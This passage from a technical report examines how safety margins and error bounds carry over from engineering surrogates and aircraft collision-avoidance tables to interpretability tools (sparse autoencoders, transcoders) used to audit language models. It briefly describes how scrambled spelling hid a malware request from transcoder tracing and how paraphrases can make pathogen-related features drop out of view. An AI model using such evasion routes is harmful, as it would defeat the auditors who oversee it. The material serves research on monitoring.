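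This guarantee is weaker than a margin for the hanger. It limits how often the error exceeds τ but not by how much, so one routed input in ten could be wrong by any amount. That share is also an average, and the error may exceed τ much more often for some kinds of input. The limit τ applies only to the extra error, so if the forest and the tree are both 50 points off, the extra error is zero and the input counts as safe.

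### Picking the best prediction

The three kinds of bound differ most when someone uses the predictions to choose among cases.

| Source of the bound | What it promises | What it assumes | After someone picks the most favourable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | no error exceeds the bound | a valid limit on how steeply the true quantity changes | still holds |
| Conformal calibration | errors exceed the bound in at most a share ε of new cases | new cases resemble the old ones | can fail badly |
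| Tolerated share | at most a share α of routed cases exceed τ | new cases resemble the old ones | allows for the gate's choice, but not for a further one |

Uddin and colleagues show how a conformal bound fails. Instead of using the gate, they predicted the tree's extra error directly, added a conformal allowance, and used the tree wherever the total stayed below τ. The allowance was valid across all inputs taken together, but this check selects inputs with low predictions, including those where the prediction is too low. The method missed the 20 percent target in 57 of 102 combinations (56 percent), and in 72 percent with a more flexible predictor.

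Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, work out how far selection can inflate an error. They first prove that an almost perfect average score is compatible with the worst possible choice. Imagine 10,000 candidate designs, of which half have a true value of 1 and the other half 0. A surrogate predicts all of them exactly, except for one worthless design that it rates at 1.1. Its R², the usual measure of how much of the variation a model explains, is

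1 − 4 × 1.1² / 10,000 = 0.9995

where 1 would be perfect. An engineer who picks the highest prediction gets the worthless design. A surrogate can also have a terrible R² and always pick correctly, for instance if it multiplies every true value by ten, because only the order matters for the choice.

That example has a single bad error in a suspicious place. Ordinary scatter also causes trouble. Suppose the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Ma and Zhao prove that if someone picks the highest of *N* predictions, that prediction is too high by at most 2σ√(ln *N*) on average. For 10,000 candidates this is about 6.1σ, and a tighter version of the proof gives 4.3σ. They also prove that in some cases the average is at least 2.3σ, so the effect is real and not just a loose ceiling. One such case has equally good candidates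 and independent normal errors, for which the average is easy to calculate:

| Candidates *N* | Average over-prediction of the pick, equal candidates | Tighter ceiling, σ√(2 ln(*N* + 1)) | Simple ceiling, 2σ√(ln *N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5σ | 2.2σ | 3.0σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ | 3.0σ | 4.3σ |
| 1,000 | 3.2σ | 3.7σ | 5.3σ |
| 10,000 | 3.9σ | 4.3σ | 6.1σ |

If 10,000 brackets all break at 200 kN and a network's predictions of their strength have a standard deviation of 5 kN, a margin of 10 kN covers about 98 percent of brackets chosen at random. But the highest prediction will typically be about 219 kN, and the margin will almost certainly be too small for that bracket.

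The inflation grows slowly with *N*, so an engineer who knows σ and trusts the proof's assumption about the error tails can use a larger margin. The inflation is smaller if the errors of similar candidates are correlated, or if one candidate is so much better than the rest that it would be selected despite the errors. If the tails are heavier than the proof assumes, the upper bounds no longer apply, and the engineer would need to know how the largest errors are distributed.

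The robot's critic shows the effect in practice. On the can task, letting the critic choose from 32 movements instead of 8 lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, to 77 percent. On a task with a simple wheeled robot, success fell from 81 percent with 8 movements to 14 percent with 1,024. The critic's errors make the robot fail its task without making it less safe, because the critic may choose only among movements that have already passed the clearance check. But the check also selects movements, and it favours those whose predicted clearance is too large. Nobody has calibrated how much this worsens the hand's error, δ.

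### Testing what the surrogate picks

Engineers usually care only about over-prediction, since a bracket that is stronger than predicted does no harm. Ma and Zhao therefore propose a one-sided guarantee. If the surrogate over-predicts by more than τ for at most a fraction *p* of candidates, the true value of the one selected from *N* candidates is at least its predicted value minus τ, with probability at least 1 − *Np*.

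As the number of candidates *N* grows, *p* must be smaller to give the same guarantee, and a smaller *p* takes more testing to establish. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and 100 candidates, the guarantee holds with at least 99 percent probability. With 10,000 candidates, 1 − *Np* is zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. In the worst case, where every bad candidate also has a very high prediction, the engineer would pick a bad one about 63 percent of the time. To show that *p* is no more than 1 in 10,000, she would have to test about 30,000 random candidates without finding one that exceeds τ.

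She can avoid the factor by testing what the surrogate picks. In each round of this audit, she draws a fresh set of *N* candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, and tests only that one. If about 300 rounds pass without a failure, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the surrogate's picks exceed the tolerance, whatever the value of *N*. The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 reactor runs. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more rounds, about three million for a rate of 1 in a million.

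Ma and Zhao tried the audit on three collections totaling 17,353 machine learning models whose accuracy after training was known. Their surrogates predicted each model's accuracy from its settings. In one collection, two surrogates built the same way over-predicted beyond the tolerance for 24.7 and 25.2 percent of random candidates. When each was used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, the first never over-predicted its pick beyond the tolerance and the second always did. They differed in whether their bad predictions were near the top of the ranking, which random tests rarely sample.

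Random testing can also make a surrogate look less reliable than it is. A deliberately pessimistic surrogate over-predicted for 4.8 percent of random candidates, hundreds of times the rate allowed by a 99 percent guarantee with *N* = 100, yet its picks never exceeded the tolerance. R² was a poor guide as well. Across the largest collection, when surrogates were trained only on below-average models, the rank correlation between R² and the quality of their picks was 0.33, compared with 0.97 for a statistic based on auditing the picks (0.80 when the audit was limited to 120 rounds).

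With 120 tests and an intended failure rate of 20 percent, Ma and Zhao computed a conformal lower limit from random candidates and another limit from audited candidates that had been chosen using the surrogate. The conformal limit held for random candidates, but it failed for 99 percent of chosen candidates in the worst of 16 set-ups. The audited limit failed for at most 15 percent of chosen candidates in any set-up. An engineer who plans to use a surrogate to choose candidates should therefore set its margin from errors on chosen candidates.

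An audit applies to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates, so the engineer has to repeat it if she retrains the surrogate or changes the source. In the experiments, 120 more tests restored a valid limit after the objective changed. Repairing a surrogate that fails takes far fewer corrections if she starts with its highest predictions. In a simulated example, replacing these with true values restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections, whereas 6,400 corrections in random order did not restore it in any case tested.

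### Storing every error

In some systems, engineers can correct all the errors, so they need no margin for them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do this for aircraft collision avoidance in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. ACAS X, a new generation of the system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, looks up its advice in a table calculated in advance. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gibibytes of memory, while a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte, so researchers have trained small neural networks to reproduce the table. Wrong advice from a network could send a pilot towards the other aircraft.

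A Safety Net combines the network with a short list of corrections. Christensen and colleagues run the network on every point of the table's grid and store the table's advice wherever the network's differs. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if the situation is not on it, so the combination agrees with the table at every grid point. Because they test the network on every grid point, they can also train it on all of them, and overfitting does no harm.

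They built Safety Nets for two simplified open-source versions of the system, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each about a million bytes.

| System | Grid points | Correct advice from the network alone | Network | Stored corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

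Even a very poor network becomes correct with a long enough list, and a better network needs a shorter list, so accuracy affects only how much memory the system uses. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units gave the best balance, and larger ones took up more space without reliably making fewer mistakes. Small networks made far fewer mistakes when trained to give only the best advice instead of a score for every option.

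Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB table, but that table serves a much larger system than these simplified ones. Their Safety Nets return only a piece of advice for each grid point, so a plain list with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than either Safety Net. They estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, modestly smaller than the plain list. Compression is easier to justify for the full horizontal system, where each part of the table would have about 1.2 billion points, but nobody has built a Safety Net of that size.

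The guarantee also covers only the grid points. The VCAS grid has 65 values for the difference in altitude between the aircraft, on average 250 feet apart. The Safety Net treats a real encounter as if it were at the nearest grid point, whereas the original tables interpolate between points. An earlier Safety Net used formal verification to check whole regions between the points, but only for a restricted set of encounters. Neither version corrects errors in the table itself, which depends on a model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

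The method works because someone can list every input and look up the right answer for each. The number of grid points multiplies with every added variable. Ten variables with 40 values each give about 10<sup>16</sup> points, and at the 46 microseconds that VCAS takes per case, checking them one at a time would take about 15,000 years. Checking an interpretable replacement network for a language model this way would take far longer, since a ten-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10<sup>47</sup> forms.

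## Measuring the error inside interpretable replacement networks

Researchers cannot check a replacement network on every prompt, but they can measure its error on a sample of text or prove a bound on that error for a small set of similar sentences. Either way, the error is in activations, the lists of numbers inside the language model, so a margin would need a limit in activations too.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

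A sparse autoencoder copies the activations *h* at one layer in two steps:

*a* = φ(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *a* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, *h* has 768 coordinates, and the autoencoder that Ladner and Althoff tested has 24,576 features. The matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> gives each feature a score, and φ sets most of the scores to zero. One common version of φ zeroes all negative scores, and another keeps only the highest, such as the top 32. The list *a* contains the strength of each active feature. The matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> holds a list of 768 numbers for each feature. The copy *ĥ* is the sum of these lists, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus a fixed offset.

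A transcoder uses the same equations, except that *h* is the input of a perceptron and *ĥ* is an estimate of the perceptron's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Transcoders do not replace the model's attention components.

Researchers train these networks to reduce the squared difference between the copy and the original, with a penalty for active features. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this training does not reward features for being readable. People or models label the features afterwards and judge each label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. A label can pass that test by describing something that merely tends to occur alongside what the feature does. Even a perfect copy could therefore have misleading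 labels that no measure of copying error would reveal.

### Reconstruction error

Suppose *h* has only two coordinates, (3, 4), and the copy is (2.4, 3.2). The error is (0.6, 0.8), so its largest coordinate is 0.8 and its length is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1. The length of *h* is 5, so the squared error is 1/25, or 4 percent, of the squared length of *h*.

Researchers usually average a ratio of this kind over many texts. The fraction of variance unexplained is

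FVU = average of |*y* − *ŷ*|² / average of |*y* − *ȳ*|²

where *y* is the original's activations, *ŷ* is the copy and *ȳ* is the average of *y* over all the texts. A perfect copy has an FVU of 0, and one that always returns the average has an FVU of 1. The ratio has no units.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on two of Anthropic's models. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at a time, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5 percent. A transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, had 235 active at a time and an error of 21.7 percent.

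Nobody has found an error value that separates safe copies from unsafe ones, so it is hard to say whether 21.7 percent is too much. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, call normalised squared error "hard to interpret in a vacuum", so they swapped copied layers into the original model and measured how much its predictions changed.

An average also hides the worst cases, as it did for the surrogate that was wrong about one pipe arrangement in 100. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals, the transcoder accounted for almost nothing the model did with the scrambled words, and they could not trace why the model refused. An auditor would particularly want to understand prompts like this one, and people who want to evade the auditor have a reason to write such prompts.

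### Agreement with the original's predictions

A more direct test is to replace every perceptron with its copy, run the whole model, and check whether its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for the 18-layer model agreed with the original on 50 percent of prompts. To exclude easy cases, they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

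The replacement model is inaccurate partly because errors accumulate. Each layer of the transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier replacements have distorted. If each of the 17 perceptron replacements in the 18-layer model independently had even a 4 percent chance of changing the prediction, all 17 would leave it unchanged only about 50 percent of the time (0.96<sup>17</sup>).

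Two papers from 2026 report much better agreement on narrower tasks. Hu and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained further to reason at length. They kept the base model's perceptrons and trained transcoders to imitate only the change this training made. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used transcoders for every perceptron in four Qwen-3 models. They prompted the models to extract a fact from a conversation, decide what to do with a stored fact, or answer a question from memory.

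| Source | What the copies replace | Test | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | all perceptrons | varied text, easy tokens left out | 50% |
| Hu and colleagues | the change made by reasoning training | text written by the reasoning model | 86.4 to 90.8% |
| Mao and colleagues | all perceptrons | 150 memory prompts per model | 97.3 to 98.7% |

These percentages are not comparable, because the tests differ in difficulty. In the second row, the base model already agreed with the reasoning model on 60.8 percent of tokens without any transcoders. With the transcoders added, the base model still does most of the computation, and its perceptrons are as hard to interpret as before. In the third row, every prompt ends partway through a fixed data format, and the model has only four permitted answers for the decision about a stored fact.

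It is also not known what level of agreement is safe. With 98.7 percent agreement, the copies differ from the original on only 2 of the 150 prompts, but an auditor does not know whether prompts about pathogens would be among the exceptions. A matching answer does not show that the copy reached it in the same way as the original. When Ameisen and colleagues asked for the country that goes with Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. If the original model uses such a chain, the cross-layer transcoder hides it.

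### When a better copy makes a worse replacement

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that a lower reconstruction error in each layer does not necessarily make the whole replacement model more accurate. They compared transcoders with a simpler copy, which keeps only the most active neurons in each of the model's own perceptrons and sets the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, this simpler copy had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always returning the average. They then trained a linear map to adjust the output of the remaining neurons.

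With this adjustment, the neurons made a better replacement model than the transcoders but still had a substantially higher FVU. Replacement quality was measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Adding further terms to the neuron copy lowered its FVU without improving its predictions. The same pattern appeared in other models. Part of the neurons' advantage may come from the linear map, since Shabalin and Piotrowski trained it partly to reduce this divergence.

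The two measures can disagree because later layers do not use every part of the activations equally. Suppose a perceptron outputs (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A copy that returns (10, 0) has a squared error of 1, and one that returns (7, 1) has a squared error of 9. An engineer who set a margin on reconstruction error alone would prefer the first copy, even though it loses the only number that later layers use.

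### Corrections for a single prompt

Researchers cannot use a replacement model to explain an output it fails to reproduce. They therefore run the original model on the same prompt, record the difference between each copied layer's output and the original's, and add it back as a fixed correction. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model. All its activations and outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt.

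The corrected copy exactly matches the original on the prompt used to calculate the correction, however bad the copy is. Suppose the original computes 3*x* and the copy computes 2*x*. When *x* is 10, the original gives 30 and the copy 20, so the correction is 10. With the same correction, the copy gives 32 instead of 33 when *x* is 11, and 50 instead of 60 when *x* is 20. A copy that always returned zero would also match at *x* = 10, with a correction of 30, so a match on one prompt is no evidence of how well the copy will do on the next. The researcher can calculate a new correction for that prompt, but only by running the original again.

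This may affect the highest agreement figures. Mao and colleagues traced their circuits in models with corrections, and when they describe the agreement test, they do not say whether they removed the corrections first. If they did not, the 97.3 to 98.7 percent agreement is little evidence of how accurate the transcoders are, because agreement would be close to 100 percent with any copy, apart from rounding errors.

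A better test of a corrected copy is to make the same change in the copy and the original and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this by changing activations. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. In another test on 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time, and the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the corrected copy's predictions. The copies are therefore useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers can test on the original.

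Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how perceptrons and transcoders respond to very small changes in their input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern of response. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely matched one of the model's own neurons. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

The size of the correction is the copy's measured error on that prompt, so an auditor could refuse to rely on the labels whenever the correction is large, as it was for the scrambled malware request. She would have to choose the cut-off by judgement, since nobody knows how large a correction can be before the labels become misleading.

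### The largest error over a set of sentences

Ladner and Althoff replace the average error with a worst case. They call a copy δ-equivalent to the original on a set of activations if no coordinate of the copy is ever off by more than δ anywhere in the set. For an autoencoder and a transcoder, this means

|*h* − SAE(*h*)|<sub>∞</sub> ≤ δ and |MLP(*h*) − TC(*h*)|<sub>∞</sub> ≤ δ

for every *h* in the set. SAE is the autoencoder, MLP the perceptron and TC the transcoder. The symbol | |<sub>∞</sub> stands for the largest absolute value among the coordinates, which was 0.8 in the two-coordinate example.

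The sets come from paraphrases. For each sentence, they picked a word with many meanings, then either replaced earlier words with synonyms from a dictionary database or had a language model rephrase the sentence around the chosen word. They ran every version through the original model and recorded the activations at that word. The set is the smallest box that contains all these activations. If two versions give (1, 5) and (3, 2), the box runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 2 to 5 in the second.

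This box also contains (1, 2), which neither version produced and perhaps no sentence would. A bound for the whole box may therefore be too pessimistic for the paraphrases that Ladner and Althoff tried. But a paraphrase they did not try may fall outside the box, where the bound does not apply.

The researchers cannot calculate the true largest error, δ\*, so they find a lower and an upper bound for it. An automated search looks for the point in the box with the largest error. If it finds an error of 0.9, δ\* is at least 0.9. A verification program then passes the entire box through the original and the copy together, and at each step encloses every possible result in a slightly larger shape. If all the differences at the end lie between −1.5 and 1.5, δ\* is at most 1.5. The researchers try different values of δ until they find a small one that passes. If the differences extend beyond the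 δ being tested, the check is inconclusive, because the excess may come from the enlargements. A typical check of one sentence at one layer took about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

For an autoencoder on the first layer of the model Llama 3.2 1B, the median δ\* lies between 0.055 and 0.225 when one word changes, and between 0.19 and 1.9 when a language model rephrases the sentence. The upper bound is about 4 times the lower bound for one-word changes and 10 times for the freer paraphrases.

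The quality of a copy is hard to judge from δ alone because the coordinates have no physical unit and, in many models, the activations grow from layer to layer. An error of 1 may be large in an early layer and negligible in a late one. Ladner and Althoff compare δ with the effect of paraphrasing. They proved that δ was below 1 for the autoencoder on GPT-2's layer 1, but paraphrasing also changed the original's activations by about that much. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the copies do get worse there. Ladner and Althoff think the error in those layers is arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

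The worst case in each coordinate can also add up to a much larger overall error. GPT-2 has 768 coordinates, and if each is off by δ, the length of the error is

√(768 × δ²) = √768 × δ ≈ 27.7δ

If only one coordinate is off, the error's length is δ. A verified δ of 1 guarantees only that this length is at most 27.7.

### Training a copy to have a smaller worst case

Autoencoders are usually trained to reduce error only on ordinary text. Ladner and Althoff retrained one for GPT-2's layer 6 with an added penalty on the size of the set of possible errors over each box. This lowered the median verified bound by about 90 percent. The number of active features on an unaltered sentence fell from 74 to 14, which should make the copy easier to read, but it reconstructed such sentences slightly less accurately. They also report that the volume of the set of possible errors shrank by a factor of about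 10<sup>779</sup>. That factor is so large mainly because there are 768 coordinates, and a tenfold reduction in each already gives 10<sup>768</sup>.

The remaining error was considerable. With the standard settings, the median verified bound δ after retraining was about 50, which allows an error of length up to 1,400. For a quarter of the test sentences, δ was above 870. Some of these bounds may be high because the verification program is imprecise, but an auditor who needs a guarantee can't assume that.

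The results also depended on the size of the box. In a separate test, Ladner and Althoff used the same box size for every sentence. Doubling the width of a small box raised the original autoencoder's median bound from 68 to 320. The retrained versions had much lower bounds at these sizes, but for the smallest boxes their bound was 30, compared with 11 for the original. A copy trained for a wide range of sentences can be less accurate close to any one of them.

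### Features that stay active

An auditor reads the labels of active features, so she may care more about which features are active than about the error in the activations. Ladner and Althoff use the Jaccard index to compare the 20 strongest features before and after a change. This unitless index is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If *k* features stay in the top 20, the index is *k* / (40 − *k*), so 10 shared features give 10/30, or 0.33.

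They tested nine copies from five model families. The table converts the copies' average indices into approximate numbers of shared features. In each case, they searched the paraphrase box for the point that changed the top 20 the most. The search may have missed the worst point, so the true worst-case number of shared features may be lower.

| Model and copy | One synonym, average layer | Full rephrasing, average layer | Full rephrasing, worst layer |
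|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 16 | 11 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 13 | 7 | 4 |

In one of Ladner and Althoff's examples, the prompt is a request to describe how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. On Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" had labels related to biology, such as mold growth and molecular biology. Ladner and Althoff built a box of activations from paraphrases, such as one with "somebody" for "someone", and found a point in it where all four had dropped out of the top eight. At that point, an auditor who looked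 for biology labels would have missed the request. But they did not show that any actual sentence produces those activations. The example therefore shows that the labels are fragile near the sentence, but not that a synonym can fool the auditor.

They also calculated how many features are certain to stay in the top 20. The verification program finds the lowest and highest score each feature can have in the box. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest score. For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features passed this test, even after retraining. The other 17 or 18 might remain active in practice, but this method can't prove it.

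A low overlap does not necessarily mean that the copy is inaccurate, because an accurate copy should show different features for two sentences that the model treats differently. GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21 percent of the paraphrases in which only one word changed. Conversely, a useless copy that always shows the same 20 features would have a perfect overlap of 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore regard overlap as informative only when δ is also small.

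No amount of overlap is known to be enough for safety either. Nineteen of the 20 features could stay the same, and the missing one could be the only sign of a pathogen. The copy may also lack a feature for the dangerous concept, in which case the auditor would see nothing wrong before or after the paraphrase.

### Whether δ could serve as the uncertainty

The verified δ could replace the uncertainty *U* in the weapons laboratories' ratio *M*/*U*, because it bounds the difference between the copy and the original model, which is the error the margin has to cover. The bound holds for every input in a stated set, so it doesn't depend on an assumed distribution as a standard deviation would.

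The guarantee still covers only one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build a separate box at each layer from the paraphrases they ran, and have not proved that every activation in one box leads to a point inside the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box would have to be about five times larger for this to hold. Without such a proof, nobody can combine the δs for individual layers into a bound for the whole model. The largest model they have verified this way is Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters.

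The margin *M* is missing. To define it, researchers would need to know how large an error in the activations can be before it hides something dangerous. Suppose they had shown that, at GPT-2's layer 6, any sign of a request about pathogens must have a length of at least 20, so that *M* = 20. A copy with a δ of 0.5 could be off by at most *U* = 27.7 × 0.5 = 13.9, which is too small to hide such a sign, and the ratio *M*/*U* would be about 1.4. The retrained autoencoder's median δ of 50 allows an error of 1,400, which is 70 times *M*.

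The figure of 20 is invented, and nobody has measured a real one. A single length may also be the wrong kind of limit, because the later layers respond strongly to some changes and hardly to others. The pruned neurons still predicted the next token well despite a large reconstruction error, but a much smaller error in a direction the later layers respond to strongly might change what the model does.

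## Margins on what the original network does

An error in the activations has no known bound, but safety claims are usually about what a language model writes or does, and some measures of that are easier to bound. An auditor could try to keep a margin on one answer's lead over another, a proven accuracy, a failure rate, or the score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

### The lead of one answer over another

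A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the token with the highest score is its most likely choice. Suppose a surrogate gives "No" a score of 12 and the runner-up, "Yes", a score of 9. "No" leads by 3, and the limit is a lead of zero, where the choice changes.

Let ε be the most by which any of the surrogate's scores can differ from the original model's. In the worst case, the original's score for "No" is ε lower than the surrogate's and its score for "Yes" is ε higher, so

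original's lead ≥ surrogate's lead − 2ε

If the surrogate's lead is more than 2ε, the original must make the same choice. The same argument covers the other tokens, because they are all at least as far behind as "Yes". With an ε of 1, the original's lead is at least 1, but with an ε of 1.6, "Yes" could win by 0.2.

To use this result, the auditor needs a value for ε, and she has to work it out from the errors in the individual layers. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proves how these errors combine, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Say that each layer of the surrogate differs from the original layer by at most δ when both receive the same input, and that no layer magnifies a difference in its input by more than a factor *L*. The error after the first layer is at most δ. The second layer magnifies it to *L*δ and adds another δ of its own, and so on. After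 12 layers, the error is at most

δ(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*<sup>11</sup>) = δ(*L*<sup>12</sup> − 1) / (*L* − 1)

For an *L* of 1.5, this is about 257δ.

| Amplification per layer, *L* | Bound after 12 layers | Bound after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.7δ | 5.0δ |
| 1 | 12δ | 24δ |
| 1.5 | 257δ | 34,000δ |
| 2 | 4,095δ | 17 million δ |

With 12 layers and an *L* of 1.5, the surrogate's lead must exceed about 515δ. A lead of 3 is enough only if δ is below 0.006. The last step, which turns activations into scores, can magnify the error further. The retrained autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 had a median verified δ of about 50.

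In at least one real network, the amplification is roughly 1.5 per layer. Andric weakened the perceptron in block 15 of TinyLlama, a small language model with 22 blocks (layers) numbered from 0. This changed the block's output by up to 4.3 and the model's final activations by up to 42.2, about ten times as much. That is an average amplification of slightly less than 1.5 for each of the six remaining blocks.

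Andric's mathematical bounds on the amplification were far larger. For five of TinyLlama's blocks, the bounds on *L* ranged from about 160,000 to 600,000. If an error passes through 21 blocks and each may magnify it 100,000 times, the bound grows by a factor of 10<sup>105</sup>. Andric's surrogate blocks used exact copies of the original weights, so they differed from the original blocks only in details of the arithmetic. On ten test prompts, the error in the assembled copy never exceeded about 2.1, and the copy predicted the text as well as the original did. The theorem is correct, but these values of *L* make its bound too large to be useful as a margin.

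The bound is so loose because it assumes that every layer's error points in the direction that the next layer magnifies most, and that errors never cancel. Appendix K also stacks pessimistic assumptions about a reactor, but it multiplies far fewer than 22 of them together. The sets of activations that Ladner and Althoff use also tend to become too large to be informative after many layers. One of their suggestions is to retrain parts of the language model until it reacts less to small changes. That would make the model easier to analyse, but an auditor assessing an existing model cannot use this approach.

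### A safety factor on a sampled error

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) respond to loose bounds with a safety factor. They want to show that an attention head, which determines which tokens a model draws information from, keeps attending to the same token when the input changes slightly. They can prove this directly for the first layer. For deeper layers, they estimate the error of their approximation by sampling, then multiply the estimate by 1.5 for the small model BERT-tiny and by 2.0 for GPT-2.

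A proven bound on this error was available, but on a four-layer test model the sampled estimate was at most 1.33 percent of it, so a factor of 1.5 covers very little of the difference. Zhang and colleagues chose the factors by comparing their certificates with borderline cases, and 450 checks found no counterexamples. This is some evidence that the factors are large enough, but a sampled estimate is still not a proof. Engineers who kept the aircraft factor at 1.5 had a similar kind of evidence.

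The input changes are also tiny, at 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. Within that range, however, the method distinguishes heads that look alike on a single prompt. Earlier researchers had assigned two heads in GPT-2's first layer the same role, detecting that a name has appeared before. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences. With the smallest input changes, they could certify one head on all 60 sentences and the other on only one sentence.

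### From one token to a whole answer

Even if the auditor had a small ε and could guarantee the next token, the rest of the answer could still be dangerous. "No" might be the start of "No, I can't help with that" or of "No problem, first you will need…".

To guarantee the rest, she needs a lead of more than 2ε at every token. If each token independently has a 99 percent chance of such a lead, the chance that all 500 tokens of an answer have it is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 percent. After the first token that differs, the original and the surrogate are continuing different texts, so agreement on the old text is not evidence of agreement on the new one.

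Language models also often choose tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores. In the usual scheme, a lead of *m* makes the leading token e<sup>*m*</sup> times as likely as the runner-up. With only two candidates and a guaranteed lead of 1, the original could still choose the runner-up up to 27 percent of the time. When a model acts as an agent, running commands and reading the results, its next input also depends on websites and files that no bound on the model covers.

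Even a perfect guarantee would only show that the original does what the surrogate does. Someone would still have to judge whether that behavior is safe.

### Proving the accuracy of the original network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a network to prove something about the network itself. They trained 151 small networks from different random starting values to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no perceptron.

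There are 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can run them all and find the exact accuracy, which is 99.92 percent on average. A shorter proof has to rely on knowing how the network works. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies the number it attends to. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, which use it to varying degrees.

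One strategy checks only sequences that contain at most three different numbers. If the network is right on these, it is provably also right on the longer list of sequences built from the same numbers. Other strategies go further and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. The proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out is as harmful as possible.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
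|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Approximate parts of the calculation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proven bound already subtracts an allowance for model error. If a developer requires 90 percent accuracy and the proof guarantees 95.3 percent, she has 5.3 points to spare and does not need to reserve any of that margin for errors in the explanation. A bad explanation lowers the bound but never raises it above the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that the bounds were tighter for networks that matched the simplified description more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

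"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" calls the main obstacle compounding structureless error. After everything understood about how the head compares numbers was separated out, the remainder was a product of four matrices that looked like noise. In one network, this remainder, which arose within a single layer, could change the difference in attention between two numbers by less than 1.85. Finding that limit required multiplying the matrices out, the heavy computation that the shorter proofs are meant to avoid. A partial shortcut gave a bound of about 5.7, a faster one gave 97, and another standard method gave 2,732. Switching from the partial shortcut to the faster one reduced the network's proven accuracy from 64 to 29 percent.

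### How far the proofs have scaled

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of how such networks work, and neither was enough to prove a useful level of accuracy.

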